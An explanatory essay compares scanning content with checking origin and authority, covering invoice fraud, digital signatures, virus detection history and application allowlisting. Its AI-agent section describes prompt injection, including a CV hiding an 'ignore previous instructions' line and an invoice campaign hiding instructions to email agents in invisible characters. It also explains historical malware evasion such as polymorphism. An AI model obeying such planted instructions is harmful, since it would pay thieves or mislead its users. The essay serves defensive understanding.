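# Scanning content versus checking origin: antivirus, allowlists, spam filters, sender authentication and AI agents

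## Two ways to decide what a computer should trust

A computer can use content inspection or origin authentication to decide whether to accept something from outside, such as a program, an email or a web page. Content inspection looks for signs of harm in what the thing contains or what it does when it runs. Virus scanners work mainly this way. Origin authentication verifies who produced or sent the thing, without judging what it contains. For example, the email standard DMARC lets a receiving mail server check whether a message really comes from the domain in its visible sender address (the part after the @).

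After a computer identifies a sender, it must still decide whether to allow what the sender requests, such as running a program, deleting a file or moving money. This decision is called authorization. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) separates it from authentication with a simple model. A guard, called a reference monitor, stands in front of every protected object and grants or refuses each request based on the principal (the person, machine or program behind the request), the operation, and the access rule for that object. Identifying the principal is authentication, which the paper describes as answering "Who said this?" Applying the rule is authorization, which answers "Who is trusted to access this?"

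The model allows a request only if the principal making it is authorized to do so, regardless of how suspicious the request looks. This depends on somebody having written a rule, but much of what reaches an ordinary computer comes from strangers whom no rule covers. Content inspection is the usual way to handle them. There are therefore three separate questions: does this look harmful, who produced it, and may that party cause this action?

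### One invoice, three senders

Suppose a small manufacturer lets an AI assistant read its accounts mailbox and make payments from its bank account. An email arrives with an invoice for $12,000 of steel brackets, under the name of a supplier the company has used for years. At the bottom is a note that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number. The examples that follow keep this wording and change only who sent the email.

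In the first case, a forger sends the message from a machine with no connection to the supplier and types the supplier's address into the From line, which email by itself allows. Close reading may not reveal the forgery, since the forger copied a real invoice. Checking the origin works well here because it shows that the message did not come from the supplier's domain, so nobody needs to consider what the supplier is allowed to request.

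If a stranger sends the same message from a properly configured domain registered last week, origin authentication succeeds, as it should, because the message does come from that domain. But this verifies only the domain name, and its owner may be a crook. Authorization should stop the payment whether or not the owner is honest, because the company placed no order with them and never agreed to pay them.

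A thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox is harder to stop. In a case U.S. Bank describes to its business customers, criminals pick an overseas supplier and break into the mailboxes of account representatives who use weak passwords. They search the mail for payment requests, then use the most recent email thread to ask the customer to change the payment instructions. The customer's manager has no reason to be suspicious, because the email does come from the supplier's mailbox. In *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center describes this use of genuine, compromised accounts as a frequent form of the scam.

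Lampson and colleagues define a relation that explains what went wrong. One principal "speaks for" another if, whenever the first makes a statement, we can believe that the second makes it too. A mailbox normally speaks for the supplier who owns it. After the break-in it no longer does, but every check on the mailbox gives the same result as before. The money therefore goes to a thief even though the text looks right and the message comes from the right mailbox.

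Authorization can catch this if the company draws the rule finely enough. Asking whether the supplier may request money is too coarse, since the answer is yes. A better question is whether an email alone may change the account the company pays into, because the company can answer no. IC3 advises verifying any change of account details through a second channel, which might mean calling a number already on file. Software can enforce a similar rule. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a control that compares each payment an AI system proposes with a list of verified accounts and a limit on the amount. The operator keeps both where the AI system cannot alter them. The thief's account number would fail this check because it is not on the list, even though it is well formed and would pass an ordinary format check.

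### Lists, errors and attackers who adapt

The list of verified accounts is an allowlist, which accepts what is on it and refuses everything else. A blocklist refuses what is on it and accepts everything else. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the older words whitelist and blacklist. In practice, the two differ in how they treat anything unknown. A blocklist of bank accounts from earlier frauds would let through an account that the thief opened yesterday. An allowlist would stop that account, but it would also hold up an honest new supplier until somebody added their details. Either kind of list can contain file fingerprints, sender names or actions, so the choice between blocklist and allowlist is separate from the choice between content and origin.

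Holding up the honest supplier is a false positive (a harmless item wrongly flagged), and paying the thief is a false negative (a harmful item wrongly passed). Microsoft (2026) found false positives while looking for hidden text in email. Attackers can write such text in Unicode tag characters, which do not show on the screen. A simple rule for detecting these characters flagged the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales because those emojis contain them. The Welsh flag emoji consists of a plain flag followed by an invisible "gbwls" and an invisible end marker.

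False positives matter more when harmful items are rare. In an invented example, one email in a thousand is fraudulent, and a filter catches 99% of the fraudulent emails but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 emails, the filter catches 99 of the 100 frauds but also flags 999 harmless messages, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false. The company can make the filter less strict so that staff have fewer false alarms to check, but it will then miss more fraud.

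Missing one fraud in a hundred matters more when the attacker is adaptive, meaning one who knows or can probe the defence and changes the attack until it passes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a guard correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can still exploit the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. Assuming independence favours the defender, because a refusal often gives the attacker information. When Mellafe Zuvic tested the payment control, the attacker was a language model that received the reason for each refusal before its next attempt.

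### How a digital signature ties data to a key

An attacker can reword an email with almost no effort, but some evidence of origin is much harder to fake. The most important kind is the digital signature, a cryptographic value showing that the holder of a private key signed exactly this data. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) lays out the procedure. Each signer has a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a corresponding public key, which anyone may have. To sign an invoice, the signer's software typically runs it through a hash function, which condenses it into a short string called the message digest. The software then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient applies the same hash function to the invoice and uses the public key to check the signature against the resulting digest. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit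 of the account number, or if the signature was made with a different private key.

Rewriting the invoice doesn't help an attacker forge the supplier's digital signature. But the attacker can steal the private key or break into a machine that signs with it, and NIST warns that the security of the whole system depends on keeping private keys secret. The attacker can also sign with their own key, as the stranger with the new domain might, and the signature will verify. The recipient therefore needs a reliable way to learn who owns each key. Lampson and colleagues remark that a message from a numbered key is not very interesting until one can deduce who must have sent it.

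### AI agents and the text they read

The assistant with access to the mailbox and the bank is an AI agent, a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next from the text so far. Developers turn it into an agent by letting some of its output trigger other software. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent as calling tools repeatedly in a loop on a user's behalf. In their example, a user wants a summary of what recent emails report about some event, saved to a file. The agent searches the mailbox, receives the results as text, uses that text to choose its next step, retrieves the messages, and writes the file. The text it reads along the way is added to the user's request, and the model makes its next prediction from both.

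Prompt injection exploits this mixing by placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system follows the text's author instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases face a similar danger from text that visitors type into web forms, but programs can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C explains that a language model has no such separation between "data" and "instructions", only the next token (a word or a piece of one).

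The invoice email can carry an injection as easily as a CV can. In October 2026, Sublime Security, an email security company, reported an invoice fraud campaign aimed at email agents as well as people. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the messages went mostly to financial controllers, with invoices for around $88,000 and faked reply chains. The sender hid an instruction for the agent in white text one pixel high, encoded in the invisible characters used in the Welsh flag emoji. A person reading the email would have seen only the fake invoice.

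An agent is exposed to this because it works on outside text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents routinely read web pages, emails and database records, and that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from the untrusted text around them. Keeping the agent to reputable sources helps less than one might hope, because approving a site does not vet everyone whose text appears on it. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, by an engineer who works on Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous websites, observes that many "known good" sites carry comments, advertisements and snippets that other people wrote.

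The developer also can't tell the agent to ignore every instruction it finds, because the agent has to follow the instructions in a tool's manual to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues also imagine an agent that is summarizing a bug report, reads there that the bug depends on a second one, and sensibly summarizes both. The wording alone may not help distinguish this welcome adjustment from an injection. In their view, the difference lies in where the text that prompted the change came from and how far it changes the task.

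### The confused deputy

Long before AI agents, security engineers called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost.

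Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could reject every file in the directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Inspecting the file name can't settle the matter, because the same name is acceptable from one user but not from another. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. He proposes replacing the file name with a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only where the user's own authority allowed.

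An agent with a payment tool is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority to pay, and a stranger's email supplies the account number. *Silent Egress* (2026) notes that in the usual confused deputy problem it is unclear which party the program is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the user intended, because a request to fetch a page and an instruction buried in that page both reach the model as text. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone can fix them as thoroughly as Hardy's compiler.

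A confused deputy can arise even when the user is correctly identified. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for this narrower case and gives the example of an employee who logs in and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, for its administrative work. If the agent answers, only authorization has failed. Origin authentication would find no forgery, and the request contains no hidden text.

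David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. This rule would also cover the invoice. An unknown correspondent cannot make payments from the company's bank account, so an agent reading that correspondent's email should not be able to either. The rule requires provenance tracking, a record of where each piece of text came from that stays with the text as the agent uses it. Without this record, a company has to fall back on reading the email and judging whether it looks like an attack. Antivirus software, email and now AI agents all test whether inspecting content can replace knowing its origin and authority, or vice versa.

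## Virus scanning, from 1984 to 2026

A virus scanner has to classify programs from unknown sources, and for a long time it had little to examine except the program itself. Before there was an antivirus industry, Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses, proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that this kind of content inspection must sometimes fail.

### Cohen's contradictory program

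*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as any program that can infect others, meaning that it inserts a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, into them. Its example virus, V, begins with the line 1234567. When someone runs a program that carries V, V searches executable files for one that doesn't start with that line and attaches itself to the front of that file. If some condition holds, such as a certain date having passed, V then does the damage its author chose. Finally, it runs the original program, so the user sees nothing unusual.

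V needs no software bug, because it runs with the permissions of whoever starts the infected program. In November 1983 Cohen put a virus into a new graphics utility on a shared Unix computer and offered it to users through the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials he gained every right on the system in under an hour, and the fastest took less than five minutes. Like Hardy's compiler, the users lent their authority to someone else without knowing it.

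The proof supposes that there is a perfect detector, D, which correctly labels any program "virus" or "not a virus". An attacker could then write a program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), that contains D and runs it on CV itself. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, and if D returns "not a virus", CV infects other programs. D is wrong in either case, so no perfect detector exists. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly for every input. CV is also an extreme case of an adaptive attacker, since it carries a copy of the defence and acts so that the defence's answer is wrong.

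Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* derives the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this for all programs. The paper's proof takes any program P, redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the files so that P itself can't infect anything, and adds an instruction to infect a file once P has finished. The combined program is a virus only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

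Evans points out that the result rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right nearly all the time. Any detector that always gives an answer must make some mistakes, so vendors have to decide how many false positives to accept in order to miss fewer viruses.

Cohen thought watching a program's behaviour would fail as well. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus but would do harm only on particular inputs, so a detector would have to judge those inputs by their appearance. Evans is more hopeful about monitors that block forbidden actions as a program attempts them. He sees no theoretical reason such a monitor couldn't be perfect, provided someone can define the forbidden actions precisely without also forbidding useful ones. The two positions are compatible because Evans's monitor enforces rules someone has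 already set, while Cohen's detector has to tell legitimate uses of a system service from illegitimate ones. That makes Evans's monitor closer to authorization than to detection.

A particular virus is also much easier to detect than viruses in general. To stop V, Cohen replaces the command that runs programs with one that first checks for the line 1234567 and refuses to run any file that contains it. The attacker can then change the line to 123456. Much of the later history of virus scanning consists of defenders adding checks like this one and attackers changing their viruses to evade them, with increasing effort.

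### A missing record of ownership

Cohen examined several computer systems to see whether they could detect a virus attack. To his surprise, none recorded who owned a program that other users ran. He thought such records would almost certainly be necessary to detect even the simplest attacks.

His 1987 paper describes a fuller version, the flow list. The system attaches to each file a list of every user who has affected it. When a program combines several files, the output's list contains everyone on the input files' lists and the user who ran the program. Access rules can then use these lists. In Cohen's example, user A may read information that both B and C have affected, or both B and D, but not information that only one of them has affected. In effect, B has to certify whatever C or D wants to pass to A. The system tracks provenance and uses it to authorize access, so it doesn't need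 to recognise viruses.

Tracing information flow exactly also takes a lot of computation. Cohen notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Approximate tracking takes less computation but has to err on the side of caution, so it wrongly marks more and more information as off limits until users can hardly share anything. After the first experiments, the administrators also banned further security experiments on their system, including the traces Cohen had planned to add. Antivirus companies went on to look for viruses in the files themselves.

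### From string search to emulation

By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the operating system of early personal computers. Nachenberg (1997) describes in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* how he and other antivirus engineers had responded by then.

The first viruses copied themselves identically into every file they infected. A researcher who received a new virus looked for a sequence of machine instructions that appeared in all of its infections and nowhere else. Such a sequence is a scan signature, a byte pattern or fingerprint that a scanner uses to recognise known malicious content. (Scan signatures are unrelated to digital signatures.) The scanner searched each executable file from beginning to end for every scan signature it had. A set of scan signatures is therefore a blocklist, and the scanner misses any virus that no researcher has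 yet seen.

This was slow on the computers of the time, so engineers looked for parts of each file they could skip. Most viruses sat at the beginning or end of a file, and almost all were smaller than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Entry-point scanning narrowed the search further. The entry point is the location of the first instruction the computer executes when a program starts, and most viruses tamper with it to make sure they run. The scanner starts there, follows any jumps until it reaches an instruction that isn't a jump, and then searches the bytes at that location.

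Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Nachenberg illustrates this with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "VIRUS" becomes "WJSVT", and with a shift of two it becomes "XKTWU". Most such viruses pick a new key for each infection, so the body looks different each time. But the decryption routine stays the same, so scanners could search for that.

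The routines were small, often with only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a short pattern is more likely to turn up in a harmless program. To reduce false positives, engineers added a second check, which they called x-raying. When the scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to decrypt the code that followed by assuming one of several simple ciphers, then looked for a known virus in the result. This often worked because many virus writers used weak encryption.

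A polymorphic virus carries a mutation engine, a program that writes a new decryption routine for each infection, so no constant code remains for a scanner to match. The routines all do the same job with different instructions, and some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of them. At first, researchers wrote a separate detection program for each engine to check the code at the entry point for instructions like those the engine produced. These programs took a lot of work to write, slowed the scanner, and easily mistook legitimate programs for viruses.

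Generic decryption relied on the fact that a polymorphic virus had to decrypt its body before the body could run. The scanner loads the suspect file into an emulator, a simulated computer where the program can't damage the real one. As the program runs, the scanner periodically searches the parts of simulated memory that have changed. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the virus decrypts its own body, which an ordinary scan signature can then match. This cut the time needed to add detection for a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours, while a virus writer might spend weeks or months on a good mutation engine. It also produced fewer false positives, because the scanner was again matching a fixed body.

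The scanner still has to stop the emulation at some point. Nachenberg estimates that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but would make the product too slow for most users. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss any virus that starts with instructions that do nothing. No rule picks the right moment for every program, and Nachenberg compares the difficulty to the halting problem. A virus writer could also use instructions that work on one model of processor but fail on the model the emulator imitates.

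Generic decryption depended on the virus body staying the same from one infection to the next. Metamorphic viruses rewrite the body as well. Augusto (2026), in *Metamorphism*, describes them as the most advanced viruses in circulation. Their engines often follow fixed rules that a researcher can study, but *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicts that language models could rewrite malicious code without such rules, which would make scan signatures much harder to build.

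### Storm puts the engine out of reach

In 2007 a family of malicious programs known as Storm made scanning more laborious without any of this sophistication. Its operators sent emails with tabloid headlines or greeting cards that led people to install it. They kept the mutation engine on their own servers, a technique called server-side polymorphism, so each copy a victim received had a decryption routine and an encrypted body but no engine for a researcher to take apart.

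Mathur and Kapoor (2007), in *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables*, watched these servers for the antivirus company McAfee. A new file appeared about every 15 minutes, usually with only the encryption key changed. Every couple of days the operators also altered the code of the decryption routine, so a scan signature for the routine would work for a day or two. They changed the decryption method itself every week to more than a month. This let them make easy changes often and save the harder ones for when they needed them.

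They had also prepared for emulators. Some versions of Storm called a Windows function with meaningless inputs and used the error code it returned as part of the decryption key. On a real computer the code is always the same. An emulator that imitates the function imperfectly returns a different code, so the decryption produces nonsense and the scanner finds nothing. Windows has so many functions that reproducing all of them, including their errors, is a large task.

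Over about a month, Mathur and Kapoor collected 60 of these files and ran each one through 26 scanners as soon as they downloaded it. No scanner identified all 60, and exact identifications were rare. The scanners did better with heuristics, looser rules about features such as a file's size, sections and unusual imports, but these rules risk flagging clean files.

Counts of Storm's variants depend on the date and on who was counting. The security company Commtouch counted a peak of more than 7,000 in one day, according to Help Net Security's *Q1 Malware Report* (2007). At that year's RSA security conference, the total was already over 40,000, according to Computerwoche's *RSA*. A variant had often stopped circulating by the time its scan signature was ready.

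The workload at antivirus companies grew accordingly. In ten years, Symantec went from writing dozens of new virus definitions a day to more than 15,000 (Symantec, 2009). Each definition also did less good. *Reputation-based Security*, by Seshadri, Ramzan and Nachenberg, reports that the average variant of the malicious program Vundo reached 18 Symantec users, and the average variant of another, Harakit, reached 1.6. A company that sends a definition for one Harakit variant to hundreds of millions of computers may protect nobody, because the variant has already reached the one or two people it was going to reach.

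### Judging a file by its history

The same three engineers, Ramzan, Seshadri and Nachenberg, describe Symantec's answer in a later paper, *Reputation-based Security*. From September 2009, Symantec's consumer products looked up each newly downloaded program in an online database that drew on reports from tens of millions of users. The database returned a reputation score between −128 and +128, along with the file's age and the number of users who had it. The product blocked files with a bad score, allowed files with a good one, and warned the user about everything in between. An administrator could set stricter rules. A large bank, for instance, might refuse any program less than a month old or with fewer than 1,000 users.

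Reputation systems judge a file by its history among other users. When attackers constantly mutate their malware, each victim gets a file that matches no scan signature, but nobody else has that file, and its rarity is a reason to suspect it. More than 75% of the malicious files that Symantec caught by reputation had reached fewer than 50 of its users. A file's history is not part of its content and doesn't prove who wrote it, but it is closer to evidence of origin than a byte pattern is.

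Warning users about rare files also hurts honest programmers. A small company's new program is as rare on its first day as a newly mutated virus, so its users will see a warning. Ramzan and colleagues call this a "quasi false positive" because the product hasn't blocked the file but has inconvenienced the user and implied that something is wrong.

Products also came to rely more on behaviour blocking, which watches a program as it runs and stops it if it tries to make changes typical of malicious software. Storm helped persuade the industry to make this shift, and vendors quoted by Computerwoche at the time agreed that scan signatures alone would no longer be enough. Behaviour blocking and reputation work well together, because an ambiguous action is more alarming in a program that appeared an hour ago than in a well-known one. A file may therefore pass the check at download but be stopped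 when it runs, which Ramzan and colleagues admit confuses customers.

### How antivirus could be "dead" and score 99.79%

In May 2014 Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president for information security, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead". Antivirus let through about 55% of attacks, according to *R.I.P. traditional anti-virus software* (Rolfes, 2014). Dye soon clarified in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014) that antivirus alone was no longer enough, although traditional methods still caught more than 45% of threats. His comments fitted a change in what Symantec sold. Antivirus still brought in over 40% of the company's revenue, but that revenue was falling, and Symantec announced two new premium security services soon after his first remark.

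Rolfes also cites RedSocks, a Dutch company that specialises in detecting malicious software, which found that antivirus products had missed just over 25% of malicious files in the first three months of 2014. Although RedSocks also had a commercial interest, its figure was less than half of Dye's 55%.

Twelve years later, the products look far better. In March 2026, the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives gave 20 consumer products the same 10,000 malicious files for its *Malware Protection Test* (2026). Each product scanned the files first without an internet connection and then with one. The laboratory then ran every file that the scans had missed, with the connection on, and counted a failure if the product didn't prevent or reverse all the file's changes.

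On average, the products detected 91.2% of the files offline and 96.8% online, and they protected the computer in 99.79% of cases. The average product missed about 880 files offline and 320 online, and let about 21 do lasting harm. Checks made when the files ran therefore stopped roughly 300 of the 320 files that online scanning had missed. The effect was clearest in Panda's product, which recognised only 56.1% of the files offline and 88.2% online but protected the computer in 99.17% of cases.

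The two results can both hold partly because Dye was talking about traditional antivirus, while the 99.79% is for complete products with online lookups and behaviour blocking. Those products include the kinds of technology that Symantec was already adding to signature scanning. The closest match in the 2026 test is the offline scan, though even that comparison favours traditional antivirus, since a modern scanner also uses heuristics.

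The choice of test files matters at least as much. AV-Comparatives used reports from users' computers to pick recent malicious files that were widespread. It stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and tested fully updated products at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to learn of even the newest files. Vendors don't get that month when an attacker writes a program for one company and uses it the same day, and such a program would hardly count as widespread. *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) made a similar complaint about an older standard collection, which left out targeted attacks and exploits for newly discovered flaws.

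AV-Comparatives began with slightly more than 10,000 files and removed some that every product had detected, oldest first, which lowers the scores a little. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) describes a test that mixes common web and email threats with targeted attacks, although the targeted attacks use well-established techniques. The two tests measure protection against different threats, and neither shows how a company would fare against a method that nobody has used before.

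A detection rate also depends on what counts as one attack. If one malicious file reaches 1,000 people and another 1,000 files reach one person each, a scanner that recognises only the first file stops half of the attempted infections but only about 0.1% of the files. Ramzan and colleagues faced this problem when they measured their own system, and chose to count users' lookups instead of distinct files. AV-Comparatives grouped similar variants so that one family wouldn't dominate its collection. Dye's percentage could mean very different things depending on how Symantec counted, so the difference between 45% and 99.79% is not a reliable measure of twelve years' progress.

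### The allowlists inside antivirus products

Products in the 2026 test also raised an average of 14 false alarms on clean files, ranging from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. AV-Comparatives notes that a product prone to false alarms can reach a high detection rate more easily, so it gives lower awards to products that raise many of them. F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection rate, 99.98%, but raised 19 false alarms each. They received a lower award than Microsoft, which had a protection rate of 99.93% and 3 false alarms.

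Vendors reduce false alarms partly with allowlists. AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms can be more frequent offline, because the product can't check a suspicious file against the vendor's online list of known good files. Symantec's system worked this way by 2010. If a scan signature wrongly matched a popular program, staff could give that program a very high reputation score. This overrode the match on every customer's computer without a software update.

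The allowlist also saved time. Symantec's products recognised 80 to 90% of the programs running on a typical computer as highly trusted, and didn't scan them again unless the file changed or Symantec withdrew its trust. That left more computing power for examining the other programs. A strict allowlist would have blocked those programs, but antivirus products use the list only to identify trusted ones. An unlisted program can still run if the scanner and the behaviour monitor find nothing wrong with it.

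## Application allowlisting

A strict application allowlist blocks every program that is not on it, including harmless ones. This removes the need to recognise malicious software, but someone has to know in advance which programs the computer's users will need. How hard that is depends on the computer and on who keeps the list.

### Integrity shells

Cohen proposed an early form of allowlisting, the integrity shell, in 1990. He had already proved that no program can detect every virus. But a virus has to modify the programs it infects, and detecting a modification is much easier. An integrity shell stores a checksum for each approved program, a short value computed from the file's contents. When a user starts a program, the shell computes the checksum again and blocks the program if the two values differ. A virus that managed to run could still alter other programs, but the shell would block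 each altered program before it could spread the infection further.

The check has to come from outside the program, because a virus at the front of the file runs before any self-check and can fake the data that the self-check reads. One virus from late 1989 also made infected files appear clean to other software that read them from the disk. To be sure that no virus was already running, users had to boot from a write-protected floppy disk.

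An integrity shell detects that a file has changed, but not whether the change is an infection or an upgrade. Somebody has to make that decision, and few customers wanted to. Bontchev, an antivirus researcher at FRISK Software, recalls in *The dark side of whitelisting* (2007) that Cohen's shell and similar products were very good at stopping viruses, but by then none of them was still on the market. He thought people preferred scanners because they could understand being told whether the computer was infected.

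### Rules by hash, publisher and path

Windows includes two allowlisting systems, AppLocker and App Control for Business (formerly Windows Defender Application Control). An administrator writes a policy of rules, which Windows checks when a program is about to start. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types* lists three main ways for a rule to identify a program: its file hash, its publisher, or its path (the folder it is in).

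A hash rule allows one exact version of a file, whatever its name or location. This is the most precise kind of rule and the most work to maintain, because every update changes the hash. An updated program won't run until the administrator adds its new hash. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that the administrator also has to remove old hashes, or users can keep running versions with known security flaws.

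A publisher rule allows files that carry a company's digital signature, so it is a form of origin authentication. It usually keeps working when the company releases an update. But many programs have no digital signature, and a simple publisher rule allows everything the company has ever signed, including old versions with known flaws. Attackers could use older versions of BGInfo, a small Windows utility, to bypass App Control, so Microsoft advises blocking all but the latest. An administrator can also set a minimum version in the rule. Neither measure helps if an attacker steals the company's signing key.

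A path rule allows any file in a given folder and needs the least upkeep, but an attacker who can put a file in the folder can run it. Such a rule makes sense only where only administrators can add files, and it is easy to get wrong. Sample AppLocker rules from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, allow programs in the Windows folder but exclude five of its subfolders, including those for temporary files and scheduled tasks. By default, App Control checks whether anyone other than an administrator can write to the location. Wildcards can also make a rule match more files than intended. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* gives an example of a rule meant for a software cache that also matches a file in a subfolder named "Malware" inside a user's Downloads folder.

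The same Microsoft guide describes how an administrator might combine these rules on a group of servers. The administrator installs all the approved software on one reference server and has Windows generate a publisher rule for everything with a digital signature. The company's own application is unsigned, so Windows generates a hash rule for it. The policy first runs in audit mode, which logs every program the policy would have blocked but lets it run. The administrator adds any missing rules, then switches to enforcement. From then on, the existing rules cover updates from the same publishers, but the administrator has to add a new hash rule for each new version of the company's own application.

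Administrators can avoid some of this work by trusting whatever installs the software. Sedgewick and colleagues describe "trusted updaters", such as a company's patching system, whose files go onto the allowlist automatically. This is a simple use of provenance tracking, because a file is allowed to run based on where it came from. An attacker who takes over the updater can therefore run programs on every computer it serves.

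App Control can also fall back on reputation. It first applies any rules that block the file, then any that allow it. If no rule applies, it can check whether the file came from an approved installer and, finally, whether Microsoft's reputation service rates the file as good. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows Defender application control*, a reference design for government computers, turns the reputation service off and relies on publisher and path rules. With the service on, a program could run even if no one in the organisation had approved it.

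### Ranum's 30 programs and Bit9's 2.7 billion files

Windows offered much weaker controls in 2005, when Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product in the 1990s, published *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. He put "default permit" (letting everything run unless something forbids it) and "enumerating badness" (trying to list everything harmful) at the top of his list. A typical antivirus package listed more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his own machine. He thought it was obviously easier to keep track of the 30 and let nothing else run, which would also stop viruses nobody had seen before.

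Managers told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every application. He replied that a chief technology officer should have at least a vague idea of what was running. He had also seen allowlisting work on a bank's website, where he persuaded his client to pass on only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed web addresses. All other requests went to a locked-down server that held little besides images and error pages.

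Bontchev's article two years later replied to Robin Bloor, who had also proposed replacing antivirus with allowlists. Bontchev asked who would keep the list. If a vendor keeps one for all its customers, the list has to include every legitimate program that any of them might use. Bit9, a company trying to build such a list, had 2.7 billion files on it and was aiming for 10 billion. The index alone took up more than 100 gigabytes. According to Bit9, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and the software-sharing site SourceForge together produced 1.35 million new executable files a day. Antivirus companies, by comparison, were dealing with a little over 5,000 malicious programs a month.

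Bontchev thought anyone processing that many files was bound to approve some malicious ones by mistake. He also distrusted the power such a list would give its keeper, who might leave out small developers or accept money from a large company to include something harmful.

Alternatively, each user can keep their own list, which is short and fairly stable. But the user must first make sure the computer is clean, which for most people means running a virus scanner. The user then has to judge every new program before adding it. Bontchev observed that people who could do this reliably wouldn't get infected in the first place. He thought allowlisting suited only tightly controlled workplaces, where a competent administrator approves a small number of programs and users can't install anything else.

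Ranum counted the good programs on one machine, while Bontchev counted those in the world. For the machine's owner, it is right to compare its 30 applications with every known virus, because a blocklist has to cover anything that might arrive, while an allowlist has to cover only what the owner uses. Ranum went too far when he added that harmful programs far outnumber legitimate ones on the internet as a whole, since Bit9's figures suggest the reverse. His 30 applications would also have consisted of many more than 30 executable files, most of which change with updates. Someone who knows the machine can still maintain a list of that size, but a vendor serving millions of strangers needs a much longer one.

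As Bontchev had predicted, scanners survived and vendors added allowlists to them. He was wrong, though, to dismiss keeping the list on the vendor's servers. He feared that a network failure would leave people unable to use their computers, but antivirus products could fall back on their other checks when they couldn't reach the list.

In 2009 Ranum debated the question with the security writer Bruce Schneier. Schneier argued in *Is Antivirus Dead?* that allowlists would improve security, but that the average user would dismiss the warnings or think the computer was broken. He added that the average company's IT department didn't know what software its staff were running and didn't want to handle all the requests for changes.

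Readers who commented on Schneier's essay had tried both approaches. One, a professional programmer, noted that he had had no infections in ten years with antivirus software, while Ranum reported one in six years with an allowlist. He added that a fixed list drawn up six years earlier would have kept him from installing the Firefox browser or critical security updates for other programs. Another reader had removed antivirus software from his family's Windows computers and let his wife and teenage children run programs only from folders they couldn't write to. He admitted that this was a pain when they wanted to install something, but his monthly scans had never found a virus. These are anecdotes, and the second reader's family had a competent administrator, which Bontchev thought most homes lacked.

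### Attacks that need no new program

Whoever keeps the list must also decide what counts as a program. Bontchev points out that computers have no firm distinction between programs and data. A web browser runs a page of JavaScript as a program, but a text editor only displays it as text. Virus writers had used the scripting languages of chat programs. They had even used the scripting language of WinHex, a tool for editing the raw bytes of a file, which few makers of allowlisting products would have thought to cover.

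Macros, which are small programs inside Word or Excel documents, are a more common problem. An office can't put every document on an allowlist, because its staff receive and edit new ones all day. The allowlisting product would have to find the macros inside each document and judge them separately. AppLocker can't control Office macros, according to Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker*, which advises administrators to set Office to load only signed and trusted macros.

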